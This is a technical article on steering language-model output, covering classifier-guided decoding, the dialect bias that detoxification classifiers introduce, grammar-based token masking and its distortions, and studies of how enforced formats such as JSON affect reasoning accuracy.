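An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token, and a text's embedding is the average over its tokens. The similar texts come from redrawing each token of the draft independently, given the rest of the draft. Because the draws are independent, the program can calculate the average embedding of these texts exactly without listing them. The formula treats the classifier as a straight line near s, so the estimate is accurate only if the draft is fairly typical and the score changes smoothly around it.

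The main test used Llama-3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, with 400 prompts and ten continuations of each. Ordinary sampling produced at least one toxic continuation for 37% of prompts. Best-of-10, which draws ten texts and keeps the best-scoring one, reduced this to 2.75%, and SConE reduced it to 0.25%. Perplexity was similar, at 15.5 for best-of-10 and 14.9 for SConE.

The difference was larger when the experimenters asked for toxic text, which the model seldom writes after a harmless prompt. SConE then produced a toxic continuation for 94% of prompts and best-of-10 for 63%, although SConE's perplexity rose to 24. This fits how the methods work, since best-of-10 can only choose among texts the base model has already written. In a test on film reviews, SConE raised the average sentiment score from 57 to 93 without raising perplexity. The size of its lead over best-of-10 in that test is uncertain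 because the paper's text and table give different figures.

These results are impressive but probably overstate how well the method works. The same classifier steered the text and scored it, so any text that exploited the classifier's mistakes would have counted as a success. The comparison also left out FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts, so it is unclear how much SConE improves on them.

### What happens when λ is greater than 1

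Krause and colleagues found that the plain Bayesian product steered too weakly for their purposes, so they raised the classifier's probability to the power of 30. Yang and Klein noted that they could strengthen FUDGE similarly, but chose not to because doing so would abandon Bayes' rule.

A target with λ above 1 is legitimate, but raising each prediction to the power λ does not sample from it. The correct V is the average of p(a | y)^λ over the possible completions, whereas raising the prediction to λ applies the power after averaging p(a | y), which generally gives a different value.

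The problem is clearest with a hard rule. Raising its weights of 0 and 1 to any positive power leaves them unchanged, so λ should have no effect. Yet in the toy model under "ends in B", squaring V lowers the probability of starting with A from 1/6 to 1/26. A power of 30 lowers it to about 10⁻²¹, so the text AB would practically never appear, even though it satisfies the rule. A high power favours tokens that make success likely early on over tokens that leave the outcome open.

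(GeDi's 30 is less extreme than it sounds, because Krause and colleagues also divide the guide's log-probabilities by the length of the text, which makes its classifications less confident.)

One of GeDi's toxicity guides sometimes cut samples off mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues think this happened because the guide could not assign a high probability to a text being harmless until the text ended, so the steering favoured ending it early. They fixed this by building in a prior assumption that the text was harmless.

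In practice, people set the strength by trial and error. Liu and colleagues, for instance, chose α = 2 after looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. This is reasonable if the aim is only to get useful text, but the resulting distribution no longer has a simple description in terms of the base model and the classifier.

### Combining several attributes

Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each of the three requirements the couplets had to meet. They combined the predictors by adding their log-probabilities, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. This lets anyone add or remove a requirement without retraining the other predictors. But it is correct only if the requirements are conditionally independent, meaning that, once the prefix is fixed, whether the text meets one requirement has no bearing on whether it meets another.

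Suppose the toy model has to end in B and also use the same token twice. Only BB meets both requirements. After an A, the two requirements have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so their product is 0.09, but the true joint probability is 0. After a B, each has a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the true joint probability is 0.5. A program that multiplied the predictions would therefore start with A, and fail, 26% of the time.

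Yang and Klein argue that metre, rhyme and sentence endings are roughly independent, which seems fair. They are less sure about topics, where they steered the text towards several related words from a list. "Rocket" and "orbit" tend to appear together, so multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance of getting both. The safe alternative is to train one predictor on the joint label, but then every combination needs its own predictor. If texts with all the attributes are rare, there may also be too few positive examples to train it.

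### What detoxification did to the text

Even a program that sampled exactly from q* would reproduce the classifier's mistakes, because the target contains them. Reducing toxicity is the best-studied case. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared PPLM with simpler methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and asked people to judge the results.

One remedy was a simple filter that drew up to four continuations, returned the first that a toxicity classifier rated almost certainly harmless, and otherwise returned the least toxic of the four. By Perspective API's scores, the unmodified model wrote at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 44% of harmless prompts. PPLM reduced this to 25% and the filter to 5%. Steering each token is therefore not always worthwhile, at least for short continuations of harmless prompts, where acceptable texts are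 common. After toxic prompts, the filter still returned a toxic text in 31% of cases.

At least three people rated each continuation in the human evaluation. On average, their toxicity ratings fell along with the classifier's scores, so the methods did make the text less toxic. But after strong detoxification, raters often disagreed with the classifier's high scores, perhaps because most of the toxic texts were gone and a larger share of the remaining high scores were false alarms. The raters also agreed only partly with one another, scoring 0.49 on the unmodified model's output, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

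The false alarms affected some groups more than others. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how much less probable harmless tweets became under several detoxification methods. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Part of the general increase probably arose because the methods were trained on online comments rather than tweets, but that alone doesn't explain the larger increase for tweets mentioning minority identities.

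GeDi's strength setting had an even larger effect. Without steering, the model's perplexity was about three times as high for tweets in African-American English as for equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting that Xu and colleagues tested, it was almost 400 times as high. Such a result is unsurprising because the exponent λ magnifies differences between the classifier's probabilities. If a classifier gives two equally polite texts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 of being harmless because of their dialects, their weights differ by a factor of 1.5 at λ = 1 and about 190,000 at λ = 30.

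Annotators also noticed the difference in the generated text. When prompts were in African-American English, all the methods tended to change the subject, and annotators preferred GeDi's output for staying on topic only half as often as with prompts in White-Aligned English.

Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and a lot of truly toxic text mentions minorities because it attacks them. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity. The problem therefore isn't specific to PPLM or GeDi, and better sampling would not remove it.

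Later in 2021, Welbl and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a larger model, more demographic groups and other kinds of text. They also found that a model could do well on the measures Xu and colleagues used and still be more biased. Newer steering methods may do better with better classifiers, but the tests of SConE don't settle this because they measured the steering classifier's scores and perplexity, without human ratings or a comparison of dialects.

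Companies also run classifiers on a reply while the model is writing it, but to stop the reply rather than to change the next token. Anthropic's system, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, scores the unfinished reply for harmful content after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high. On real traffic it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, so wrongful refusals rose by at most that much, and it required 23.7% more computation. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens all exchanges with a classifier that needs little computation and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a small fraction of the computation needed to run the second classifier on everything.

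## How does a hard rule become a filter on tokens, and what does the filter distort?

People use classifiers for qualities such as politeness because these have no exact definition, but many hard rules can be defined exactly. For example, a program that expects JSON, a text format that lists named values between braces, either can read the model's output or can't. Masking enforces such a rule without exception. At each step, it gives zero probability to every token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy and rescales the other tokens' probabilities.

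### Rules that a prefix can break

Masking needs a test of whether at least one acceptable text begins with a given prefix. Alpay and Senturk allow a token if the prefix still passes this test with the token added, and they allow the end-of-text token only if the text is already acceptable. Every text that reaches the end-of-text token therefore obeys the rule.

The test must check whether the text so far can still be completed in a way that satisfies the rule. Suppose the text must consist of 16 brackets that balance. A program that only checked for brackets closing too early would accept nine opening brackets in a row, even though only seven places would remain to close them. A correct test also compares the number of unclosed brackets with the number of places left. This only takes counting, but for some rules, such as the knapsack rule, the test is intractable.

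For other rules, the test is easy but useless because almost every prefix passes. A text that opens with an insult can still be polite overall if it later condemns the insult, and a wrong calculation can end with a correction. Masking therefore suits rules that a prefix can break in a way no continuation can fix, such as data formats, programming language syntax, or a requirement that code call only existing functions.

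### From a pattern to a table of tokens

A regular expression is a compact notation for a text pattern, such as a date or a phone number. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) showed how to turn a regular expression into a table of allowed tokens, and implemented the method in an open-source library called Outlines. Their example pattern for decimal numbers allows any number of digits, then at most one decimal point, then any number of digits. The example vocabulary has five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1".

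The first step converts the pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one character at a time. Each character moves it to a new state or makes it reject the text, and some states count as acceptable places to stop. Two states are enough for this pattern:

| State | Tokens that keep the state | Tokens that change the state | May the text end here? |
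|---|---|---|---|
| No point yet | "42", "1" | ".", ".2" | yes |
| Point already written | "42", "1" | none | yes |

The second step fills in the table by running every token through the automaton from every state. A token can contain several characters, so it may pass through several states. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives the general condition that a token is valid if it leads to a live state, meaning a state from which some path reaches an acceptable stopping place.

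All this happens before generation starts. During generation, the program only tracks the current state and looks up its row, which takes about the same time however large the vocabulary is. The library that Willard and Louf used for comparison tested all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens at every step, rereading the output from the beginning each time.

One of their demonstrations also shows that the guarantee covers an answer's form but not its accuracy. Asked when Noam Chomsky was born, GPT2-Medium produced rambling text about 1895 and a place near Paris. When a pattern restricted the output to a year starting with 19, the model answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

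Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, build the table with well-studied algorithms for automata. They treat the conversion of tokens into characters as a second automaton, which reads tokens and writes characters, and connect its output to the automaton for the rule. They report that their system prepares a rule about 7,000 times faster than Willard and Louf's. The combined automaton accepts every way of dividing a valid text into tokens, so the model can write "foo" as a single token or as "f" followed by "oo". Koo and colleagues also provide shortcuts for rules that are awkward to write as patterns. One requires the model to copy a passage from a given text, such as the user's message, which prevents it from inventing a quotation.

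### Why grammars need a parser

A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it would have to track how many are open with a fixed number of states. This limit affects ordinary data. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a web page described in JSON, in which every component can contain components of the same type.

A context-free grammar can describe such nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, a rule might define an expression as either a number or another expression in brackets. Recognising these texts takes a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. It adds a symbol to the stack when a bracket opens and removes it when the bracket closes. The stack can grow without limit, so no finite table can list the allowed tokens for every possible stack. Instead, a parser follows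 the text as the model writes it and returns the allowed tokens at each step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses such a parser.

Koo and colleagues extend their method to grammars that a parser can follow without guessing, which cover the syntax of most programming languages. Their system rejects any other grammar, which its writer must then revise.

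Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of texts always allow the same tokens, but the way a grammar is written affects how much computation masking takes. They compare two grammars that both accept every string of a's and b's. One builds a string by adding a letter at a time, and a parser does a constant amount of work per letter. The other builds it by joining any two shorter strings. A parser that records all the ways to do this does work at each letter that grows with the square of the text's length, even though no token is ever forbidden.

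### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

Grammars for code and data are usually written in terms of symbols such as names, numbers and punctuation marks. A scanner groups characters into these symbols, and a parser checks the order of the symbols. The model's tokens need not line up with them. Koo and colleagues give the example of the function call `foo(x="bar")`, in which a model may write `x="` as one token that contains a name, an operator and the start of a quoted string.

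Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (*Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, 2024) use the term "bridge tokens" for tokens that span more than one symbol. A simple engine blocks them because it allows only tokens that fit inside a single symbol. In one example, a model writing JSON would normally have used a token that combines a space with a quotation mark, but the engine blocked it and the model wrote a tab instead. The output was still valid JSON, but it consisted largely of tokens the model would rarely choose, which can make its answers less accurate.

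Templates cause a similar problem. To save time, some systems insert the fixed parts of the output, such as field names, and use the model to generate only the values. The system may split this fixed text into different tokens than the model would have generated. Token healing partly fixes this. It removes the last token of the fixed text and has the model generate a replacement that starts with the removed characters. If the fixed text ends in a quotation mark, for example, the model can generate one token that covers both the mark and the next few letters. But the rest of the template keeps its original tokens. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the output had a perplexity of about 25 even with token healing, compared with 4 for the model's unconstrained output.

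Their own engine, DOMINO, allows bridge tokens everywhere. Before generation, it works out which symbols, or parts of symbols, each token would pass through from each state of the scanner, and arranges these sequences in a tree. During generation, the parser only has to discard branches that don't fit the grammar at that point. After "(12", for instance, the scanner alone would accept another opening bracket, but the parser rules it out. Because DOMINO does most of the work in advance, it adds almost no delay. It can run nearly twice as fast as unconstrained generation when combined with speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little computation and has the model check them together. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) also analyses the vocabulary and the grammar's symbols together, but aims to shorten the preparation, which can be slow for complicated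 grammars.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call an engine minimally invasive if it can produce every valid output that the unconstrained model could. Such an engine can still change the probabilities of those outputs, however.

### Structured output as a product

Masking is now routine in the software that runs language models. According to Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, the popular serving systems SGLang and vLLM both include the XGrammar engine, and SGLang also includes the older Outlines. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that offer such features to developers.

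OpenAI introduced its version, Structured Outputs, in August 2024. A developer supplies a JSON Schema, which specifies the fields a reply must have and the type of value in each. OpenAI converts the schema into a context-free grammar and uses it to mask the model's tokens. Preparing a schema usually took less than ten seconds at launch, but could take up to a minute for a complex one, and OpenAI stored the result for later requests. OpenAI had also trained the model to follow schemas. In its own tests on complex schemas, training alone achieved 93% reliability, and masking raised this to 100%.

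OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, promises that replies will always follow the schema, without missing fields or values outside a permitted list. The exceptions are replies in which the model refuses a request for safety reasons and replies that reach the length limit before they are complete. The second exception applies to masking in general, because a text that is cut off can be a valid prefix without being a valid text. OpenAI's announcement also warned that the values can be wrong.

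According to the guide, some features of JSON Schema are unavailable for performance or technical reasons. dottxt's *OpenAI Comparison* lists several, including `allOf` (which combines several sets of requirements), a choice between alternative schemas for the whole reply, and truly optional fields. A developer who wants an optional phone number therefore has to make the field compulsory and accept a placeholder when there is no number. dottxt makes a competing product and so has an interest in the comparison, but if it is right, the restriction changes the criterion itself. A reply that leaves out the phone number would satisfy the developer's original rule, but the filter now gives it zero weight.

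### How masking changes the probabilities

The exact next-token rule multiplies each token's probability by V, the probability that the base model would produce an acceptable text after choosing that token. Masking replaces V with 1 if any acceptable completion exists and with 0 otherwise. It therefore applies the same multiplier to a token that almost always leads to failure, but has some acceptable completion, as to one that almost always leads to success.

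Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, identified this problem and illustrated it with strings of five bits. Their grammar accepts any such string that starts with 1, but only one that starts with 0, namely 00000. This makes 17 valid strings. Özgü and colleagues work through the case of a base model that writes five random bits, so that all 32 strings are equally likely:

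| String | Base model | Target q* | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the other 15 strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Both first bits can lead to a valid string, so masking leaves each with a probability of 1/2. After a 0, it forces four more zeros, so 00000 also gets probability 1/2. With V(0) = 1/16, V(1) = 1 and Z = 17/32, the correct probability of a first 0 is (1/2 × 1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. Masking therefore makes 00000 eight and a half times too likely, even though it is minimally invasive here, since all 17 valid strings remain possible.

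Park and colleagues ran their example on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, with a prompt that asked for a binary string ending in 1. Without masking, the model complied about 90% of the time. When they masked its output with the five-bit grammar, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model often began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) accepts this diagnosis but notes that ASAp, the sampler Park and colleagues proposed as a remedy, can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

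The same thing happens in ordinary programming. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete a call to the PyTorch 2.0 function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gave a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, came second at 19%. The model gave only 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which exists but does something else.

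Masking made `matrix_power` the most likely result, at 58%. The token "matrix" passed the test because some valid names start with it, and the model chose it 60% of the time. The model then gave "rank" a probability of over 99%, but the mask blocked it and left "power" as the main alternative. The correct function is 96 times as likely as `matrix_power` in the base model, and the target distribution would preserve that ratio, but masking made `matrix_power` almost three times as likely as the correct function.

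### When masking is accurate

Nie and colleagues prove that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities exactly when V is the same for every allowed token. For example, if the rule only fixes how a text begins, V is 1 for all tokens after the required opening, so masking causes no error. The more V varies among the allowed tokens, the larger the error can be.

They measured the error as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common. In the five-bit example, it is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44. For Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats and reached 0.996 on the balanced strings of 16 brackets.

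The bracket result is an extreme case, since the model would almost never produce a valid string on its own. The JSON results are closer to practical use, but each format allowed only 3 to 24 different texts, few enough to compute the target exactly. These measurements don't show how large the error is for real formats, which usually allow far more texts.

Speculative decoding does not correct the error that masking introduces. Its acceptance rule preserves the distribution of the model that checks the drafts, which is why engineers often call it lossless, but with masking that distribution is already the masked one. Nie and colleagues tested 33 combinations of models and rules, and the samples always stayed within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

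### The KL cost of masking

Reddy and colleagues derive a formula for how far masking moves the output from the base model. Let α(prefix) be the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed next tokens. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by α. Write m for the resulting distribution over texts. For a valid text y, multiplying along the tokens gives

m(y) = p(y) / [ α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T ]

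where α₁ is the value of α before the first token, α₂ the value before the second, and so on, with the end token included as the last step. Dividing by p(y) and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log( m(y) / p(y) ) = −log α₁ − log α₂ − … − log α_T

The KL divergence of m from p is the average of the left-hand side over texts drawn from m, so

KL(m‖p) = average over m of Σ (−log α_t)

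Each step therefore adds a penalty of −log α. The penalty is zero if the model was certain to choose an allowed token and about 4.6 if it gave the allowed tokens 1% of the probability. In the five-bit example, every α is 1 for the strings that start with 1. For 00000, the last four bits each have an α of 1/2, so the total penalty is 4 log 2, or 2.77. Masking produces 00000 half the time, so the average penalty is 1.39.

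Some of this cost is unavoidable, since even q*, the closest distribution that always obeys the rule, has a divergence of log(1/Z), here log(32/17) or 0.63. Since q*(y) = p(y)/Z for every valid text, subtracting one divergence from the other gives

KL(m‖p) − log(1/Z) = KL(m‖q*)

The remaining 0.75 is therefore the distortion that masking adds. At each step, masking makes the smallest change that excludes the forbidden tokens, but these changes don't add up to the smallest change in the distribution over whole texts.

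The formula for m(y) shows that masking multiplies a text's target probability by Z divided by the product of its α values. Masking thus favours texts such as 00000 or `matrix_power`, where at some point the model gave little probability to the allowed tokens and the mask forced one of them. Reddy and colleagues describe the bias as one towards prefixes that are easy to keep valid, but their own formula implies the opposite.

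A mask can remove most of the probability at a step without distorting the distribution over valid replies. Suppose every valid reply must start with a brace, and the model gives the brace a probability of 0.001, a negative log probability of 6.9. Masking the other tokens multiplies the probability of every valid reply by 1,000, so their ratios don't change. If the later steps also preserve these ratios, masking samples exactly from the target distribution q*. The replies may still be worse because the model rarely starts with a brace, but that weakness is in q* itself, so a more accurate sampler would reproduce it.

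## When does enforcing a valid form make the answer worse?

Masking can make code less likely to work, which matters more to someone who wants working code than whether it is a faithful sample from q*. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* using TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks that every value has the right type. ("Alignment" here means agreement between the model, the checker and the programming language.) They masked tokens with a filter based on a type checker that can judge unfinished programs.

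They ran six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on the 159 problems of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests. They also ran the weakest and strongest models on the 390 problems of MBPP, a similar set. They used three temperatures and ten runs per setting, generating about 100,000 programs.

The models solved more problems without the filter in every setting, although the difference was not statistically significant in two of them. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without the filter and 72.3% with it. The share of its programs that compiled also fell with the filter, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some programs never reached an end. At high temperatures, the filter made weaker models' programs compile more often, but those models still solved no more problems.

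### A checker that rejects valid programs

The type checker did not support imports, user-defined types or forward references, which are uses of a function before the line that defines it. Forward references are difficult for any filter because it must check the call before the definition exists. Without the filter, Gemma-2-2B, the weakest model, wrote 4,231 HumanEval programs that compiled, and the checker rejected 982 of them.

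One problem was to count even and odd palindromes. Without the filter, the model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. The filter let the model write "is" but blocked the rest of the name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number. It then wrote the palindrome test in a helper function that the program never called. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same obstacle made the model repeat itself until it reached the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens.

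These runaway programs, which Biagiola and colleagues emphasise, account for only part of the loss. Qwen-2.5-32B exceeded a limit in 3.5% of its filtered HumanEval runs, so they can explain at most 3.5 of the 10 points. The rest must come from finished programs that were wrong and from checker crashes.

The criterion is wrong because it gives zero weight to valid programs, but some of the damage also seems to come from the masking itself. Even with this criterion, an exact sampler would probably have defined `isPalindrome` before calling it, which the checker allows. Masking kept "is" because one permitted name began that way, just as it kept "matrix" in the PyTorch example. Li and colleagues found that their sampler AdapTrack, which can go back and change earlier tokens, did up to 7.84% better on HumanEval than masking with a type checker.

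### Training the model to suit the checker

If the checker can't be extended, the model can learn to avoid what the checker rejects. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned two models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed the checker and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model and problems | Filter, before | No filter, before | Filter, after | No filter, after |
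|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, HumanEval | 32.0 | 35.7 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 44.9 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 72.3 | 82.3 | 77.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 70.1 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 80.1 |

Training recovered more than half of the larger model's loss. The smaller model's gap on HumanEval nearly closed, but only because its unfiltered programs got worse. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not depend on whether a program solved the problem. The training problems also came from the two test sets, so training may help less on new problems.

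### A complete checker, and small omissions

The result was reversed for TOML, a configuration file format with syntax simple enough for the filter to accept every valid document. Biagiola and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference document.

| Filter | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
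| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |

The complete filter improved the 2B model's score by 54% and the 32B model's by 2.5%, in relative terms. The 2B model gained most because about 40% of its unfiltered documents contained errors. The 80B model made almost no syntax errors, so the filter had almost nothing to correct.

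Forbidding one optional space cut the 80B model's score by 97%, and nearly all its runs exceeded a limit. The space doesn't change a document's meaning, but the model presumably writes it almost every time. Forbidding comments or dotted keys (a shorthand for nested values) did not lower the score. The damage therefore depends on how much of the model's probability an omission from the grammar removes, rather than on the size of the omission.

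Biagiola and colleagues advise designers to put soundness (accepting only valid programs) ahead of completeness (accepting all valid programs), because soundness provides the guarantee. Their own results seem to favour completeness. The TypeScript checker, which was close to sound but incomplete, did harm, while the TOML filter helped even though it was complete but let through some errors, such as duplicate keys. A compiler can catch invalid programs after generation, but it can't recover good programs that the filter blocked.

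### The dispute over JSON and reasoning

With JSON, the rule is usually complete, and the dispute is over whether the format interferes with the model's reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary prose answers with JSON, XML and YAML on several models. JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, usually scored worst on the reasoning tasks. The largest drop was on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names. GPT-3.5's JSON replies to it always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to answer before writing out any steps.

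The strongest objection came from Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*. Kurt works for the vendor dottxt, but his criticism is specific and easy to check. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With better prompts, he reran the three reasoning tasks on one of the same models, Llama-3-8B:

| Task | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
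| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced these results. He also noticed that Kurt's unenforced prompts had asked for JSON too on the first two tasks, so the comparison measured the effect of enforcing JSON but not of requesting it. When Castillo compared prose with JSON, Llama-3-8B still did about equally well in both, but GPT-4o-mini did worse with JSON on shuffled objects. It scored 95% in prose and 90% with an enforced schema, and 93% and 66% when the prompt included three worked examples.

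Tam and colleagues' prompts made enforcing a valid form look more harmful than it is, but some models do lose accuracy on some tasks even with reasonable prompts.

### Is it the request or the enforcement?

Asking for JSON in the prompt changes the base model's distribution p, while enforcing JSON changes how the program samples. If the answers get worse because of the request, a better sampler won't help.

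In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, testing six open models and four formats on maths, science and logic problems. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed one from the request alone. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had previously worked on samplers that correct the distortion caused by masking, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

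Reddy and colleagues found the opposite on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that Lee and colleagues also used. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, asking for JSON lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 9 to 28. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when asked for JSON and 47.6% when forced to write it. The schema had a field for reasoning steps before the answer, so a lack of room to reason doesn't explain the drop.

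Scoring may explain some of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that automatic extraction missed correct answers in structured replies, so they had another language model judge the maths answers. Reddy and colleagues required only a correct answer from unenforced replies. Their scores for enforced replies are identical to those in their main results, which also required a valid format, so the enforced replies may have been scored more strictly. But most of the enforced replies were valid, so the format requirement alone can't account for a loss of 20 points.

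The choice of models probably matters more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points but lowered the newer Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. Lee and colleagues' figures also imply a drop of about 2 points for Qwen3-8B. Reddy and colleagues tested only older models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, the recent commercial models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did as well when asked for a format as they did in free text, or slightly better. When the format was enforced, GPT-5.4-nano still did well with JSON but lost 59 points on the maths problems with XML.

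The way a product enforces structure can matter more than the format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems. JSON mode lowered accuracy by 9 points, a drop that was not statistically significant, and elaborate JSON instructions lowered it by 26. Forcing the model to reply with a function call cut accuracy to 10%, because in practice it wrote only the call's arguments, with no reasoning before them.

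### Reasoning first, then applying the rule

In a toy example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 using a schema that allowed only an answer, with no room for reasoning. It answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, the first intermediate result. When it could work through the problem beforehand, it correctly answered 14.

The simplest remedy is to let the model answer in prose and then ask it to convert the answer to the required format. Tam and colleagues found that this scored almost the same as prose alone on most models. In Lee and colleagues' writing tests, asking Qwen3-32B to write directly in LaTeX, a typesetting language, lowered its quality score by 6.8 points, while converting a finished text lowered it by only 0.5. Letting the model think before it wrote in LaTeX did not reduce the loss.

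In *CRANE* (2025), the model alternates between free reasoning and constrained output within one reply. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that a grammar which permits only final answers reduces what a model can work out, and proves that suitable extra rules in the grammar can prevent this. In the terms used here, CRANE changes the criterion so that free reasoning followed by a valid answer also has a weight of 1. It improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over both ordinary masking and unconstrained generation on GSM-Symbolic, where answers are formulas, and FOLIO, a set of logic problems. As Reddy and colleagues point out, it can't help when the receiving program needs valid structure from the first token.

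Their own method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, covers that case with two passes:

1. The model writes a free draft, including its reasoning.
2. The program adds the draft to the prompt, and the model writes the final output under the mask.

The receiving program sees only the second output. The model can also write several drafts. The program then keeps the output whose allowed tokens were most probable, as measured by the product of the α values.

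Adding a second pass raised average accuracy across six models and four sets of problems from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1B model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for a 14B model. The second pass added little time. A 7B model took 1.78 minutes for all of MATH-500, compared with 1.57 minutes for masking alone.

Some of the gain comes from writing more tokens. When both methods had the same total budget on MATH-500, the draft raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 14.0% to only 17.4%, compared with 15.0% to 38.2% without that restriction. The 1B and 8B models kept more of their gains.

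Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to a lower KL cost of masking. A draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask has less to change. The average probability of the allowed tokens did rise, from 0.46 to 0.82 for the 1B model. But the draft also contains the worked-out answer, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. Having the answer seems at least as important, because when the draft was wrong, the final output was right at most 3.3% of the time. When the draft was right, the second pass still lost the correct answer in 16 to 27% of cases, even though its task is mostly copying.

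### When a hard rule helps

Enforcement helps most when the model can find the right answer but often gets the form wrong. FOLIO is an extreme case, because it requires translating sentences into a strict logical notation. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, models given only instructions or examples produced a valid and correct translation at most 1% of the time. Masking raised this to between 15% and 23%, even without a draft.

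A rule can also help by listing the possible answers. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode matched or beat prose on several classification tasks. It made Gemini 1.5 Flash much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because it prevented answers outside the list. Classification tasks like these also need less written reasoning than maths problems.

The rule has to accept what the model would normally write, including its usual spacing and order of definitions. Designers can test this before deployment by running the checker on unfiltered outputs known to be valid. The TypeScript checker would have failed this test, since it rejected almost a quarter of Gemma-2-2B's working syntax. Tighter rules also need a separate accuracy test. When Reddy and colleagues required GSM8K answers to be integers instead of text, a 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 45.9%, even though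 the correct answers were integers.

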